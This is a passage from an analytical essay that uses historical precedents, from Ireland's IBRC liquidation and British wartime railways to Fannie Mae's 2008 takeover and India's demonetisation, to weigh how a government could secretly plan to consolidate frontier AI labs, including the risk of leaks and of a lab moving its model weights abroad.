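Secrecy also caused problems that would have arisen at any speed. The Houses of the Oireachtas' *Report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2016) reprints the secret memo that went to the cabinet on the day of the leak. In it, officials warned that the state could lose money because they had been unable to involve the bank in planning its own liquidation. In October, KPMG had used limited information to estimate the state's likely loss at between €1.5 billion and €8.8 billion. Most of that range came from different assumptions about the value of the loans, and advisers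 with access to the bank's files might have narrowed it.

The memo also gave KPMG's preliminary estimate of the liquidation's total cost, €30 to €35 million, and forecast that the asset sales and transfers would finish in 2013. By January 2025 the fees had reached €319.4 million, according to The Irish Times' *IBRC liquidators hand €360m over to State as wind-up nears end* (2025), and the liquidators were still selling assets. The secrecy probably explains only part of the higher cost and the delay. The Department of Finance's *Seventh Progress Update received from the Special Liquidators of IBRC* attributes one of the later delays largely to COVID-19, and the war in Ukraine made some assets hard to sell.

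Legislators also had to vote on one part of the deal without knowing how far the other part had got, although the cabinet had seen it. Ministers had read in the memo that Ireland had reached agreement with the ECB, but Noonan told the Dáil that night that "no deal has been done". Both statements may be defensible, because the ECB's governing council did not take note of the arrangement until the following afternoon.

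### Why a partial leak can be worse

Ireland was fortunate in how its secret came out. The news agencies called the government before most creditors knew anything, and once they published, everyone could read the same story. If a consolidation plan leaked to an AI lab, it would more likely be because a former colleague privately told one executive, and nobody would call the White House to check.

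Suppose the government plans to take over every lab on June 30 and one lab finds out on June 1. That lab could copy its weights abroad within the week. Officials unaware of the leak would still go ahead on June 30, believing they had exclusive control of the models. No lab would have moved if the plan had stayed completely secret. If the government had announced it openly, every lab would have had the same warning, and the government could have issued a standstill order the same day. It can't easily issue one in response to a private leak, because the order would reveal the plan to all the other labs.

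The lab that hears of the plan first is likely to be the one with the most former staff in government, the most powerful investors or the largest defense contracts. It may well be one of the labs whose models the government most wants to control. Besides trying to escape, it could lobby for its own managers to run the merged entity, or for terms that favor it over its competitors, who would not know that there was anything to negotiate. Early notice might therefore give one lab an advantage over the others in a consolidation meant to end the race between them.

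This isn't inevitable, because the lab might not believe the rumor, or might choose to bargain, as Pierre Moussa first did at Paribas, if that seemed safer than moving its weights. A leak can also do some good if it exposes a bad plan in time. But these outcomes depend on decisions by the lab or the leaker, which the government wouldn't control.

If officials discover the leak, they have to choose between acting before they are ready and waiting while the lab prepares. Noonan acted at once. His bill had been ready for months, but he still had to introduce it before the ECB agreement was final, which he said he would have preferred to avoid. He also had to secure only one bank, which the state already owned. A government whose plan to consolidate AI labs had leaked would have to secure several private companies at once, and might have trained technicians for only two of them.

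A policy of acting as soon as the plan leaks also lets the leaker choose the date. Shane Ross, an independent member of the Dáil, complained that the country had "been bounced" into the law at a time of someone else's choosing, according to RTÉ's *Michael Noonan says IBRC action taken to secure assets*. With AI labs, the leaker could be an official who wanted the takeover to happen sooner, or a foreign government that wanted it to go badly.

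## How did wartime governments prepare industrial takeovers?

Governments preparing for war have mostly shared their takeover plans with the industry and hidden them from foreign enemies, and sometimes from their own legislatures. Ireland's finance department, by contrast, hid its plan from the bank it meant to close. Wartime history therefore applies only partly to AI labs, because a takeover plan can't surprise a lab that helped to write it.

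### Britain's railways

On the night of August 4, 1914, Britain took control of almost all its railways under the Regulation of the Forces Act 1871. The Act let the government take over railways in an emergency, so the railway companies had known for decades that this could happen.

The operational plan was much newer. If Germany attacked France, Britain might send a small army, the British Expeditionary Force, and getting it to the ports would take hundreds of trains. Until January 1911, the government forbade the officers planning this move to discuss it with anyone outside the War Office, including the railways. According to *A fruitful collaboration*, a history of the preparations, the officers produced only hypothetical projections. Henry Wilson, who took over the planning in August 1910, found that the scheme lacked the detail needed to carry it out. He told his superior that no timetable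 from his office had practical value until the railway companies had gone through it.

Ministers shared the secret with the railway companies that month, and the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, asked only that everyone keep the existing secrecy as far as possible. Wilson's office sent the companies a list of every army unit, with its size, starting station, port and required arrival time. The London and South Western Railway, which ran the port of Southampton, coordinated the work. A specialist clerk took each train's arrival time at the port and traced its journey back to the point where it would enter the company's lines. The neighboring company then traced it back across its own lines, and so on to the unit's home station. Only the London and South Western held the whole program, which limited what an indiscreet manager elsewhere could reveal.

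Outsiders could still guess that a plan existed. In 1912 a contributor to another railway's staff magazine wrote that its managers probably had a secret timetable for mobilization. The contributor was right, but disclosed nothing about the trains, the ports or the destination.

Planners also had to keep revising the timetable, because the army changed the make-up of its units every year and rescheduling one train disrupted others. They expected to need four months to incorporate the changes of December 1913, and the new version came into force on April 1, 1914. A plan for AI labs would probably go out of date faster, because labs often change their suppliers and security systems, and officials who couldn't ask the labs might not notice the changes.

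In November 1912 the government also formed the Railway Executive Committee, made up of the general managers of nine leading companies, later twelve. *Forging a relationship*, from the same history, describes its first meeting, where the responsible minister promised that the government "had no idea of running the railways themselves". The state would give binding instructions and the managers would carry them out. A year later the committee had an office with direct telephone lines to government departments and the railways.

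On July 31, 1914, one of the managers, Sam Fay, learned by coded telephone call that the precautionary stage had begun. *A Popular History of The Great War* records that the government announced state control four days later, with immediate effect. The War Office informed 130 companies by letter, and the committee became responsible for 98% of Britain's railway mileage. The public learned of the planning only then, from press coverage such as the newspaper report *English Railways Under State Control*, which said that the committee had existed for some time and had prepared plans. Troop trains began reaching Southampton on August 8.

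The railways' owners had little reason to resist. They kept their shares, their own managers stayed in charge, and the government agreed to maintain their net income at its 1913 level.

Secrecy created a political problem, though. The planners had concealed the scheme from Parliament and much of the government, so ministers who did not know about it had no chance to ask for a plan with more options. On August 2 Asquith asked whether the army could mobilize immediately and sail later. An officer showed him a diagram of the train movements and explained that separating the two steps would mean new orders for every unit and every railway. Three days later the expedition's commander, Sir John French, proposed sending it to Antwerp instead. Other officers replied that the timetables assumed the shorter voyage to France, and the navy would not guarantee the longer one. *A fruitful collaboration*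 concludes that the timetables locked Britain's army into a partnership with France's but did not decide whether Britain went to war.

After the war the government dissolved the committee. A separate, ordinary law, the Railways Act 1921, forced most of the railway companies to merge into four large groups. When another war approached, the government went back to using a committee of managers. The National Archives' *Records inherited and created by the Railway Executives, 1914-1918 and 1939-1947* dates the order to September 1, 1939, two days before Britain declared war.

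### American radio

In the United States, the Navy openly wanted to own commercial radio permanently. The Navy distrusted the leading operator, American Marconi, because it was a subsidiary of a British company.

The companies first discussed a draft radio bill with officials on November 21, 1916, more than four months before the takeover. The bill would have let the president close or take over stations in peacetime and let the Navy buy coastal stations from willing sellers. In December the secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, went further and asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. American Marconi, leading engineers and most amateur associations fought the bill at public hearings, according to *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), part of a history of naval communications. The companies lobbied because they had a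 good chance of winning and because they could not move their coastal stations abroad.

When the United States broke off relations with Germany, Congress had not yet voted on war, but an act of 1912 already let the president take over or close radio stations in war or public peril. In *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, Daniels argued that this power was insufficient because he wanted control in peacetime too, but it was enough for a wartime seizure. President Wilson used it on April 6, 1917, the day the United States declared war. His order, *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917, Office of the Historian), took effect that day, and the Navy assumed control on April 7.

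The Navy could absorb the radio stations so quickly partly because it already ran its own. It had 55 at the start of 1917 and took over 59 commercial ones, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. No US agency is publicly known to train frontier AI models, so a government taking over labs would depend much more on the labs' own staff.

Daniels then used the war to get the ownership that Congress hadn't given him. The Navy cited wartime necessity to buy Federal Telegraph's stations and, later, most of American Marconi's. The New Zealand Herald's *American Wireless* (1918) carried the official announcement of the Marconi purchase, made in Washington on December 4, more than three weeks after the armistice. The New York Herald (1918) reported that the purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111.

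Hearings on the radio bill resumed on December 12, and the purchases caused an angry dispute. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania told Daniels that he "took over the commercial systems without the consent of Congress". On January 16, 1919, the committee unanimously shelved the bill, and it was never revived. The purchases may not have been the only reason, because the Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses. But the purchases let opponents attack Daniels's methods as well as his policy. On March 1, 1920, the government returned the stations it had seized but kept the ones it had bought.

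### How the Navy helped to create RCA

While Daniels was losing in Congress, General Electric was about to sell a more valuable asset abroad: the Alexanderson alternator, a transmitter that could reliably send radio messages across oceans. The British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of it and offered just over $3 million for 24 transmitters. Britain already controlled the world's undersea cables, and naval officers feared that the sale would give it control of the world's radio too.

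The Navy persuaded General Electric to end its negotiations with the British, so it did not need a standstill order. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that an officer named Hooper first got the company to delay the deal until Admiral Bullard, the new director of naval communications, took up his post. On April 7, 1919, the two officers met Owen Young of General Electric in New York. Hooper recalled in the magazine Radio Broadcast that Young became convinced that continuing with the British would be unpatriotic. Over two days of meetings, the company's directors voted to end the negotiations.

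Bullard also told Young privately that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. Wilson's role got no public scrutiny until 1929, but the firms that were to merge learned of the plan early. Later in April, American Marconi's vice president, Edward Nally, went to the Navy Department to ask what was happening. Hooper said that the Navy wanted foreign owners out and that he would suggest keeping American Marconi's staff together in the new company. In May, Young invited Nally to join forces, and Nally became the new company's president.

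Navy and company lawyers drafted an agreement in which the Navy would urge Congress to give the new company a monopoly of long-distance radio. Daniels had the authority to sign it, but he wanted to consult the cabinet and Congress first because the agreement seemed to create a monopoly. General Electric went ahead without him. After two months of talks, the British parent sold its shares in American Marconi on September 5, partly because it believed that Congress might legislate against foreign ownership. The possibility of a law passed openly therefore helped bring about the merger, even though Daniels's own bill had failed.

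The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was founded on October 17, 1919, and took over American Marconi's business on November 20, seven and a half months after the New York meeting. AT&T bought into RCA in 1920 and Westinghouse in 1921. RCA is probably the closest precedent for merging a frontier industry, since it combined the most advanced technology and its main owners in one company at the government's urging.

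RCA gave the government American ownership but little control. Its charter barred foreigners from being directors or officers and limited them to 20% of the voting stock. A naval officer could present the government's views at board meetings. RCA soon refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who didn't use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that some people at RCA were set on a monopoly, and Young asked him to be patient. Public resentment eventually led the House to order a Federal Trade Commission study of the industry.

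Under the agreement that Daniels left unsigned, RCA was to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. A government that merges AI labs by persuasion could make Daniels's mistake. Before the merger, while the companies still want something from the government, it would need to settle who may use the merged lab's models.

### The mobilization plans of the 1930s

The US War Department spent the years between the world wars preparing to direct the whole economy. In the 1930s it published several editions of an Industrial Mobilization Plan, the last in 1939. The plan proposed wartime agencies to allocate materials, control prices and manage labor, and it relied on Congress to pass most of the necessary laws once a war began. Throughout this period, officers surveyed thousands of factories and discussed with their owners what each could make.

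Publishing the plan gave critics years to attack it. Senators investigating the arms trade objected that it would give too much power to the military and big business, and labor unions feared that the government would conscript workers. No company is known to have moved abroad to escape the plan. Most manufacturers could expect profitable contracts, and businessmen would help run the new agencies.

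In August 1939 the administration appointed a War Resources Board to review the plan. Its chairman, Edward Stettinius, also chaired US Steel. Most of its other members came from business, and none came from labor unions or farm groups. These appointments angered many of President Roosevelt's supporters, while opponents of entering the war saw the board as a step toward it. Roosevelt dissolved the board that autumn and withheld its report, which came out only after the war. The main complaint was about the board's membership, which was already public, so withholding the report did not address it.

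When rearmament sped up in 1940, Roosevelt set up a weaker advisory commission under a 1916 law instead of putting the plan into effect. He created the War Production Board, which had broad powers over industry, only in January 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Years of detailed planning had not settled who should hold that power, the question the critics had raised from the start.

### The Manhattan Project

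The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was much more secret. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide joined by contract, so it was not a takeover of an industry. The companies' senior managers knew the project's purpose, but most of its more than 100,000 workers did not. The project took property mainly from landowners at its sites. In Tennessee, some farming families had only a few weeks to leave and didn't learn why until the war was nearly over.

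The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. The money came first from funds at the president's disposal and later from the Army's budget, under headings that hid its purpose. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three leaders of the House about the bomb in February 1944 and four senators that June, and they got the money approved without open debate. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wartime spending, had asked about the project's plants in 1943 but dropped the matter at Stimson's request. Truman got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president.

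Soviet intelligence knew more about the atomic bomb project than nearly all of Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and Theodore Hall, another physicist there, also gave them information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. The simple model in the previous section counts a leak as one event, but this secret reached one of the governments it was meant to be kept from while the American public still knew nothing.

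Sudden silence could also expose a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI labs, which talk to officials every week, might likewise suspect a takeover if those officials suddenly became careful about certain subjects.

### Was Eldorado an exception?

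The bomb project needed uranium, and one of the few sources was Eldorado, a Canadian company with a mine in the Northwest Territories and a refinery in Ontario. In June 1942 British officials asked Canada to bring the company under government control. An announcement would have drawn attention to uranium, so C. D. Howe, the minister of munitions, arranged for the government to buy shares in secret.

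Howe worked with Gilbert LaBine, who ran Eldorado. LaBine agreed to sell the government his own shares and to buy more from other shareholders without revealing who they were for. In January 1944 the government used its wartime powers to expropriate the rest, and Eldorado became a state company. The process took about 19 months, and the secret share purchases did not give Canada firm control over the company during that time. Eldorado committed most of its output to the Americans, which dismayed the British officials who had first asked for the takeover.

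Eldorado is therefore a partial exception. The government deceived the company's ordinary shareholders, who sold without knowing that the buyer was the state, but the company's head knew about the plan. The shareholders also had few ways to thwart it. If they had found out, they could have held out for a higher price, but they could not have moved the ore.

| Case | People in the industry who knew beforehand | Main groups kept in the dark | What owners could have put out of reach |
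|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | General managers | Germany, Parliament, much of the government | Very little |
| US radio stations | All the main companies | Nobody, as to the Navy's aim | Very little |
| RCA | Managers of General Electric and American Marconi | The public and most of Congress | Rights to the alternator |
| Mobilization plans | Manufacturers | The public, as to the board's report | Some money and machinery |
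| Manhattan Project | Contractors' senior managers | Enemies, the Soviet Union, most of Congress | Very little |
| Eldorado | The company's head | Enemies, the public, other shareholders | Very little |

A government planning in secret to consolidate AI labs would have to work without the industry's help, and the owners would have an asset they could copy in an hour. None of these cases combines both conditions. Britain tried to plan without the railways, but the plan it had by 1910 was unworkable. The alternator was the most movable asset in these cases, and the Navy approached its owner directly with an offer of a part in the new company.

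War also made the companies more cooperative. They had a common enemy and large government orders, and many of their managers wanted to help. Even then, governments couldn't count on consent. During the Korean War, steel companies sued over Truman's seizure of their mills. An AI lab facing a peacetime merger with its competitors would have less reason to cooperate.

The Eldorado method might work with a lab whose chief executive favored consolidation and would help buy out the investors, but it would do nothing about the other labs. If the government confided in one chief executive, that lab would also gain the same head start over its competitors as it would from a private leak.

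Officials could learn some of what they need to know without telling anyone about a planned takeover. Before 1914 the British army and the railways practiced together every year in public maneuvers. In September 1912 the companies ran 209 trains for an exercise in eastern England. It taught both sides how to load and move an army, but didn't reveal where the army might go in a war. A government could similarly run drills with AI labs to prepare for a theft of model weights. Its technicians would learn which accounts can copy the weights and how to lock those accounts, and the labs would have their own reasons to take part. But a lab that already suspected a takeover might see the drill as a rehearsal for it.

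## What happened when peacetime governments seized firms or assets by surprise?

Peacetime governments have sometimes hidden a takeover from the owners, which wartime planners seldom did. The United States did this with two mortgage companies in 2008, and Mexico with its private banks in 1982. In 2016 India cancelled its larger banknotes without warning the people who held them. India took over no company, but few governments have tried so hard to surprise the owners of something easy to hide.

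### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and bundle them into securities, which they guarantee. Congress chartered both companies, but private shareholders owned them. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, about half of the U.S. total. Falling house prices were using up what little capital they had.

The government asked openly for emergency powers. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, saw a risk that the request would confirm how weak the companies were, and that a refusal from Congress could then set off a panic. *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* (Jester, Kabaker and colleagues, 2018), an account by former Treasury officials, describes how he consulted congressional leaders and the companies before proposing his plan on July 13.

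Congress passed it on July 30 as the Housing and Economic Recovery Act. The Act let the Treasury invest in the companies until the end of 2009, limited only by the national debt ceiling. It also created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which could take over either company as conservator if the company was badly short of capital or ran its business unsafely. Shareholders could not sue directors for agreeing to a takeover in good faith. The companies still had enough support in Congress to get a clause added that required their consent before the government invested in them. Paulson told the Senate that he might never need the powers, comparing them to a bazooka that you may not have to take out if people know you have it.

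The secret part lasted several weeks. In August, bank examiners reviewed the companies' figures and found that losses could reach $60 to $70 billion, which suggested that both companies were already insolvent. In *On the Brink*, Paulson (2010) writes that he and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke decided that month that the government should take over the companies. He thought that if the companies learned of the plan, they would go to Congress or the courts, and the delay would cause the panic he was trying to prevent. On September 4 he told President Bush, "The first sound they'll hear is their heads hitting the floor."

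By then lawyers, examiners and computer specialists were standing by to secure the companies' offices, trading floors and records. Paulson had also picked two new chief executives, one of whom was on vacation in the Caribbean and did not yet know he had been chosen.

The FHFA summoned the existing chief executives on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Their meetings began just before 4 p.m. on Friday, so that the stock market would be closed by the time the first one ended. Paulson drove into the garage to avoid being seen, but Bernanke walked in through the front door, where a Wall Street Journal reporter spotted him. Major newspapers carried the news on Saturday morning. Both boards heard the terms that day, and Paulson announced the takeover on Sunday before the Asian markets opened, so the firms had about two days' notice.

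Fannie Mae's managers were furious, but neither company fought. It is hard to say how much surprise contributed. The government could have seized the companies without their consent, shareholders could not hold the directors liable for agreeing, and neither company could still raise private money. Resisting would have gained them very little even with a month's warning.

The takeover may also have been less secret than Paulson believed. Financial Advisor's *How Paulson Gave Hedge Funds Advance Word of Fannie Mae Rescue* relies on a fund manager who attended a meeting with Paulson seven weeks before the takeover. The manager's lawyer told him to immediately stop trading the companies' shares. Fannie Mae's shares stood at $14.13 on the day of the meeting and fell below $1 on the Monday after the takeover. If this account is right, a few investors heard that a takeover was possible before Congress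 had passed the law.

### What went wrong in 2008

On August 25, less than two weeks before the takeover, Treasury officials learned that FHFA examiners had just sent both companies letters confirming that the companies had enough capital, which they could have shown to a judge. Only the FHFA could appoint a conservator, so the Treasury had to persuade the examiners to change their assessment. By Paulson's account, they agreed only on the day before the meetings. Secrecy may have contributed to the problem, since examiners who knew the Treasury's plan would probably not have sent the letters. But the examiners also used a weaker legal standard than the bank regulators, and the two sides would have disagreed about that even without the secrecy.

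Keeping the plan from the companies also made receivership less practical. In a receivership, the FHFA would have wound the companies up, and it would have had a couple of days to decide which of their contracts to honor. Jester and colleagues doubted that the government could do this without the companies' help, and saw no chance that the companies would help confidentially. They had other objections to receivership, including the risk of lawsuits, so they might have chosen conservatorship anyway.

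The plan also left the companies' eventual fate undecided. When Bush asked about it, Paulson replied that he did not want to start "a holy war" over it and would describe the takeover as a time-out. Frame, Fuster and colleagues (2015), in *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, judge that conservatorship stabilized the mortgage market but point out that it was meant to be temporary. Eighteen years after the takeover, it is still in force. In October 2026 the current Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected to deal with the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. A month later Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart*, described the latest attempt to return them to private hands as a failure.

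The government eventually invested $191 billion in the rescue, about three times the losses examiners had estimated. By 2018 it had recovered the money through more than $285 billion in dividends from the companies.

### What the shareholders won

Shareholders have spent more than a decade in court, mostly over the 2012 "net worth sweep", in which the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the companies' fixed 10% dividend to the government with a payment of nearly all their profits. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the shareholders' claim that the agencies had no authority to do this (Howe, *Despite constitutional violation, court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants*, 2021). The 2008 Act bars courts from restraining the FHFA when it acts as conservator, and lets it put the public's interests ahead of the companies'. In August 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal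 of another shareholder group's claim that the sweep took their property without compensation (Orrick, *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit*, 2025).

One claim succeeded in July 2026, when a different appeals court upheld a judgment of $812 million, including interest, because the sweep had violated shareholders' reasonable expectations under their contract. FindLaw's *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* reproduces the opinion, in which the judges held that the 2008 Act rules out injunctions but allows damages for breach of contract. By the end of 2022 the companies had paid the Treasury $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old formula, so the damages come to about 0.5% of that difference.

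None of these rulings reversed the takeover. The clause that most protected the government had been passed openly by Congress five weeks before the surprise takeover. It may have protected the government too well, because it also made it easier for the government to take the profits four years later.

### Mexico's banks

In the summer of 1982 Mexico was running out of dollars. It had borrowed heavily abroad, oil prices were falling, and savers who expected the peso to collapse were moving their money to the United States. The IMF's *The Mexican Crisis* dates the start of the emergency to a telephone call on August 12. That month Mexico told its foreign creditors that it could not repay them on time. It also decreed that holders of dollar accounts in Mexican banks could withdraw only pesos, at a rate well below the market's. Both moves gave people who still had savings in Mexico a strong reason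 to expect something worse.

President José López Portillo had three months left in office. A handful of people prepared the nationalization, including the economist Carlos Tello and the president's son, José Ramón. The serious work probably took only weeks, though Tello had favored the idea for longer. The finance minister and the head of the central bank, who would have to deal with the consequences, found out at the last moment. Both men and the president's son later gave their accounts in *Nacionalización bancaria. Tomo I* (2018), from CEEY, a research center named after Manuel Espinosa Yglesias. He lost the country's largest bank in the nationalization, so the collection may favor the former bank owners.

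López Portillo announced in his annual address to Congress on September 1 that he was nationalizing the private banks and imposing controls on foreign exchange. The banks' owners had no notice. Maxfield writes in *The International Political Economy of Bank Nationalization* that many in the audience stood to applaud, the president wept, and one banker fainted.

The government closed the banks until the following Monday, as NZPA's *Experts to explain bank take-over* reported. Long queues formed at cash machines, and many employers said they couldn't pay that week's wages, according to a news report in the newspaper archive Papers Past. The closure gave the state time to install its own managers, but ordinary customers were the first to suffer from the surprise.

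López Portillo justified the seizure by blaming the private banks for capital flight, which he put at $22 billion or more over two or three years. Carlos Abedrop, the president of the Mexican Bankers' Association, disputed this. Even if López Portillo was right about the banks, taking them over could not bring the money back, because it belonged to depositors and was already in American accounts and property. The state surprised the banks' owners, but their branches could not have left the country anyway, and it acted too late to keep the savings in Mexico.

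The exchange controls were meant to keep the remaining money in the country. A black market in dollars developed almost immediately, and the next president, Miguel de la Madrid, loosened the controls in December. Money kept leaving in the following years. Nobody knows exactly how much, because people hide such transfers and economists have to infer them from gaps in the trade and payments figures.

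Historians still disagree about why López Portillo expropriated the banks. Abedrop opens his essay in CEEY's *Nacionalización bancaria. Tomo II* (2018) by noting how many guesses there are. Adrián Lajous claims, in the title of his contribution to CEEY's *Nacionalización bancaria. Tomo III* (2018), that the president did it to calm his existential anxieties. Others think the president believed his advisers' economic case, or wanted somebody to blame. An open process would have forced him to give reasons that others could test. CEEY's *Reflexiones politológicas* (2018) calls the decision arbitrary and argues that later presidents did not make important decisions that way.

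Businesspeople held protest meetings under the name "México en la Libertad" (Mexico in Freedom), and some went into opposition politics. The bankers sued, but in November Congress and the state legislatures amended the constitution to reserve banking for the state, and no court gave the banks back. The state had also acquired the banks' shares in many industrial companies, and it soon began selling those stakes.

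The Mexican government sold eighteen nationalized banks in 1991 and 1992 for about $12 billion, in most cases to new owners. Another financial crisis began in December 1994. Many of the banks needed a government rescue, and foreign banks eventually bought most of the industry. *Quarter Century of Sovereign Debt Crises*, a history of the period, traces Mexico's weak bank lending to these successive changes of structure and ownership. The nationalization was not solely to blame, because the government also sold the banks in a hurry and supervised them poorly afterwards.

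Peru tried something similar in 1987, but with warning. President Alan García announced that he would nationalize the banks, but he needed Congress to pass a law first. While Congress debated it, the main owners of Banco de Crédito, the largest private bank, sold a controlling stake to the bank's employees to keep it from the state. Del Angel reports in *Bank Nationalization* that public opposition, led in part by the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, stopped the plan. In Mexico, López Portillo's surprise gave the state control of the banks before his opponents could organize, though it is doubtful that the country was better off for it.

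### India's banknotes

At 8 p.m. on November 8, 2016, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced on television that all existing 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. People could deposit the old notes in a bank account until December 30, but could exchange only small amounts directly for new ones. Modi wanted to catch counterfeiters and people with hoards of untaxed cash. With a month's warning, tax evaders could have bought gold or property with their old notes instead of having to explain them to a bank or lose them.

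The government and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, had discussed the plan for about six months without its date leaking. Newspapers reported in October that a new 2,000-rupee note was coming, but most readers had no reason to connect it with the old notes.

Secrecy left the country unprepared. The government had to replace about 24 billion notes. India has only four note presses, and rushing to print replacements in advance would have alerted printers, transport firms and bank managers across the country. The RBI had built up a stock of 2,000-rupee notes but had very few of the new 500s. Many people therefore waited hours for a 2,000-rupee note that few shops could change.

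The new notes were also a different size, so they didn't fit the trays in the cash machines. Technicians had to refit some 200,000 machines on site. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, said the government could not have sent the technicians beforehand without giving the plan away. The refitting took weeks, during which officials repeatedly changed the limits on how much people could withdraw or exchange. KCUR (2019) describes people leaving their jobs to stand in line, and businesses collapsing because their customers had no cash.

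In *Cash and the Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues (2018) estimated the damage from voiding 86% of the cash in circulation overnight. New notes reached some districts faster than others, for reasons that had little to do with how their economies were doing, so the researchers compared districts using satellite images of lights at night and employment surveys. They found that the cash shortage lowered output and employment by at least 2 percentage points in the last quarter of 2016. Bank lending fell by a similar amount. These effects faded over the next few months. The true loss was probably larger, because a comparison between districts misses any harm that all of them suffered equally.

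Hoarders mostly avoided losing their money. The government's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that more than a quarter of the old money might never come back, but the RBI reported in 2018 that 99.3% of it had been returned. Some tax evaders bought gold on the night of the announcement. Others spread their cash across the bank accounts of relatives, employees and paid strangers, or used it to pay wages months in advance. The policy did not fail completely, because tax officials could investigate unusual deposits afterwards.

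India kept its plan well hidden until 8 p.m. on the first day. After that, holders of untaxed cash had 52 days to find a way around the rules, because the government couldn't shorten the deposit period without ruining honest people too.

### Could India have kept the secret and still asked Parliament?

Vivek Narayan Sharma challenged the policy in court the next day. The Supreme Court upheld it by four votes to one on January 2, 2023, more than six years later.

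The case depended on one clause in the law that governs the RBI. According to The Wire, it lets the government cancel "any series" of notes on the recommendation of the RBI's board. The government wrote to the board on November 7 to propose the cancellation, and the board recommended it the next day.

In *Vivek Narayan Sharma v. Union of India* (2023), the majority of India's Supreme Court treated confidentiality as essential to a measure like demonetisation, because advance news would have defeated its purpose. The majority held that the government could initiate the measure, and that "any" series of banknotes could mean every series. The Leaflet reports that it also found the clause did not give ministers too much power, since they remain answerable to citizens through Parliament. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to Union's 2016 Demonetisation Scheme* adds that the majority considered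 the measure proportionate to its aims.

Justice B. V. Nagarathna disagreed. She thought the clause covered only particular series of notes, and only when the RBI itself had the idea. In her view, the board had not thought independently about a proposal that reached it a day before. She believed a government that wanted to cancel all the notes needed legislation, and The Hindu quotes her description of Parliament as the "nation in miniature".

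Nagarathna did not ask the government to give up secrecy. Supreme Court Observer's *Demonetisation Judgment* summarizes her view that the government could have used an ordinance, a temporary law that takes effect immediately and lapses unless Parliament approves it afterwards. India had canceled large notes by ordinance in 1946 and again in 1978. An ordinance would have made ministers defend the plan in Parliament within weeks, while they could still change how they carried it out, though it would not have got more notes printed. The court's review came far too late to allow such changes, and even Nagarathna did not try to undo the policy.

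### Why did some surprises work better than others?

| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Mexico's banks | India's banknotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preparation | Several weeks | Probably weeks | About six months |
| Notice | About two days | None | Four hours, then 52 days to deposit |
| Evasion prevented | Perhaps lobbying and lawsuits | Little, as the savings had already left | Little, as 99.3% of the money came back |
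| Problems made worse by secrecy | Contradictory letters, no plan for an ending | Closed banks, unprepared officials | Too few notes, cash machines that didn't fit them |
| Courts | Left the takeover in place | Left the banks with the state | Upheld the policy 4–1 |
| Markets and output | Mortgage market stabilized, shares collapsed | Black market in dollars | Output at least 2 points lower for a quarter |

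The American takeover came closest to doing what its planners wanted. One possible reason is that legislators had debated the enabling law that same summer, with these two companies in mind, and had decided in advance who could act, on what grounds, and what courts could do about it. Mexico and India also had laws to rely on, but had not written them for the occasion. Mexico's decree cited an expropriation law from 1936, and India's clause dated from 1934.

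Paulson's target was also much narrower than Modi's. His teams had to secure two companies, and a few dozen people could prepare for that without anyone noticing. Modi's policy affected more than a billion people, too many for any secret group to prepare for. How well a government can prepare in secret therefore depends partly on how much it is trying to take.

Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered. The American case had the most recent law, the narrowest target, the best preparation and the assets that were hardest to move. Any of these could explain the result, as could the fact that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were insolvent and needed the government's money. The cases are also famous, and a different selection could lead to a different conclusion. Ireland's bank liquidation leaked despite its narrow target and ready draft.

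A profitable AI lab would have more to lose than Fannie Mae did, and more reason to fight. A copied model also works whether or not any government recognizes it, whereas India could make hidden banknotes worthless by refusing to honor them. Two days' notice would be more than enough time to move a lab's weights, though it gave nobody time to move $5 trillion of American mortgages.

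## Which powers can be drafted in advance, and how fast could they be used on an AI lab?

In 2008, Henry Paulson took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a law that Congress had passed that summer with those two companies in mind. No such law exists for AI labs. A president who wanted control of them now would have to use older statutes, which Congress wrote for steel mills, telephone exchanges and foreign bank accounts. His lawyers can draft the orders years ahead so that he only has to sign them, but those orders can use only the powers the law already gives him.

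Goitein (2024), in *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, compares standby laws to an advance medical directive, because Congress uses them to set down its best guess about what a president might need in a crisis that moves too fast for a vote. Goitein, who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Senate that declaring a national emergency gives the president access to more than 130 of these powers. The president has to publish the declaration and specify which powers he means to use, and it lapses after a year unless he renews it. Aides can therefore prepare the declaration, the order and the instructions to agencies in secret until around the time he signs, which could be enough for a government planning a dawn raid.

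### The bank holiday of 1933

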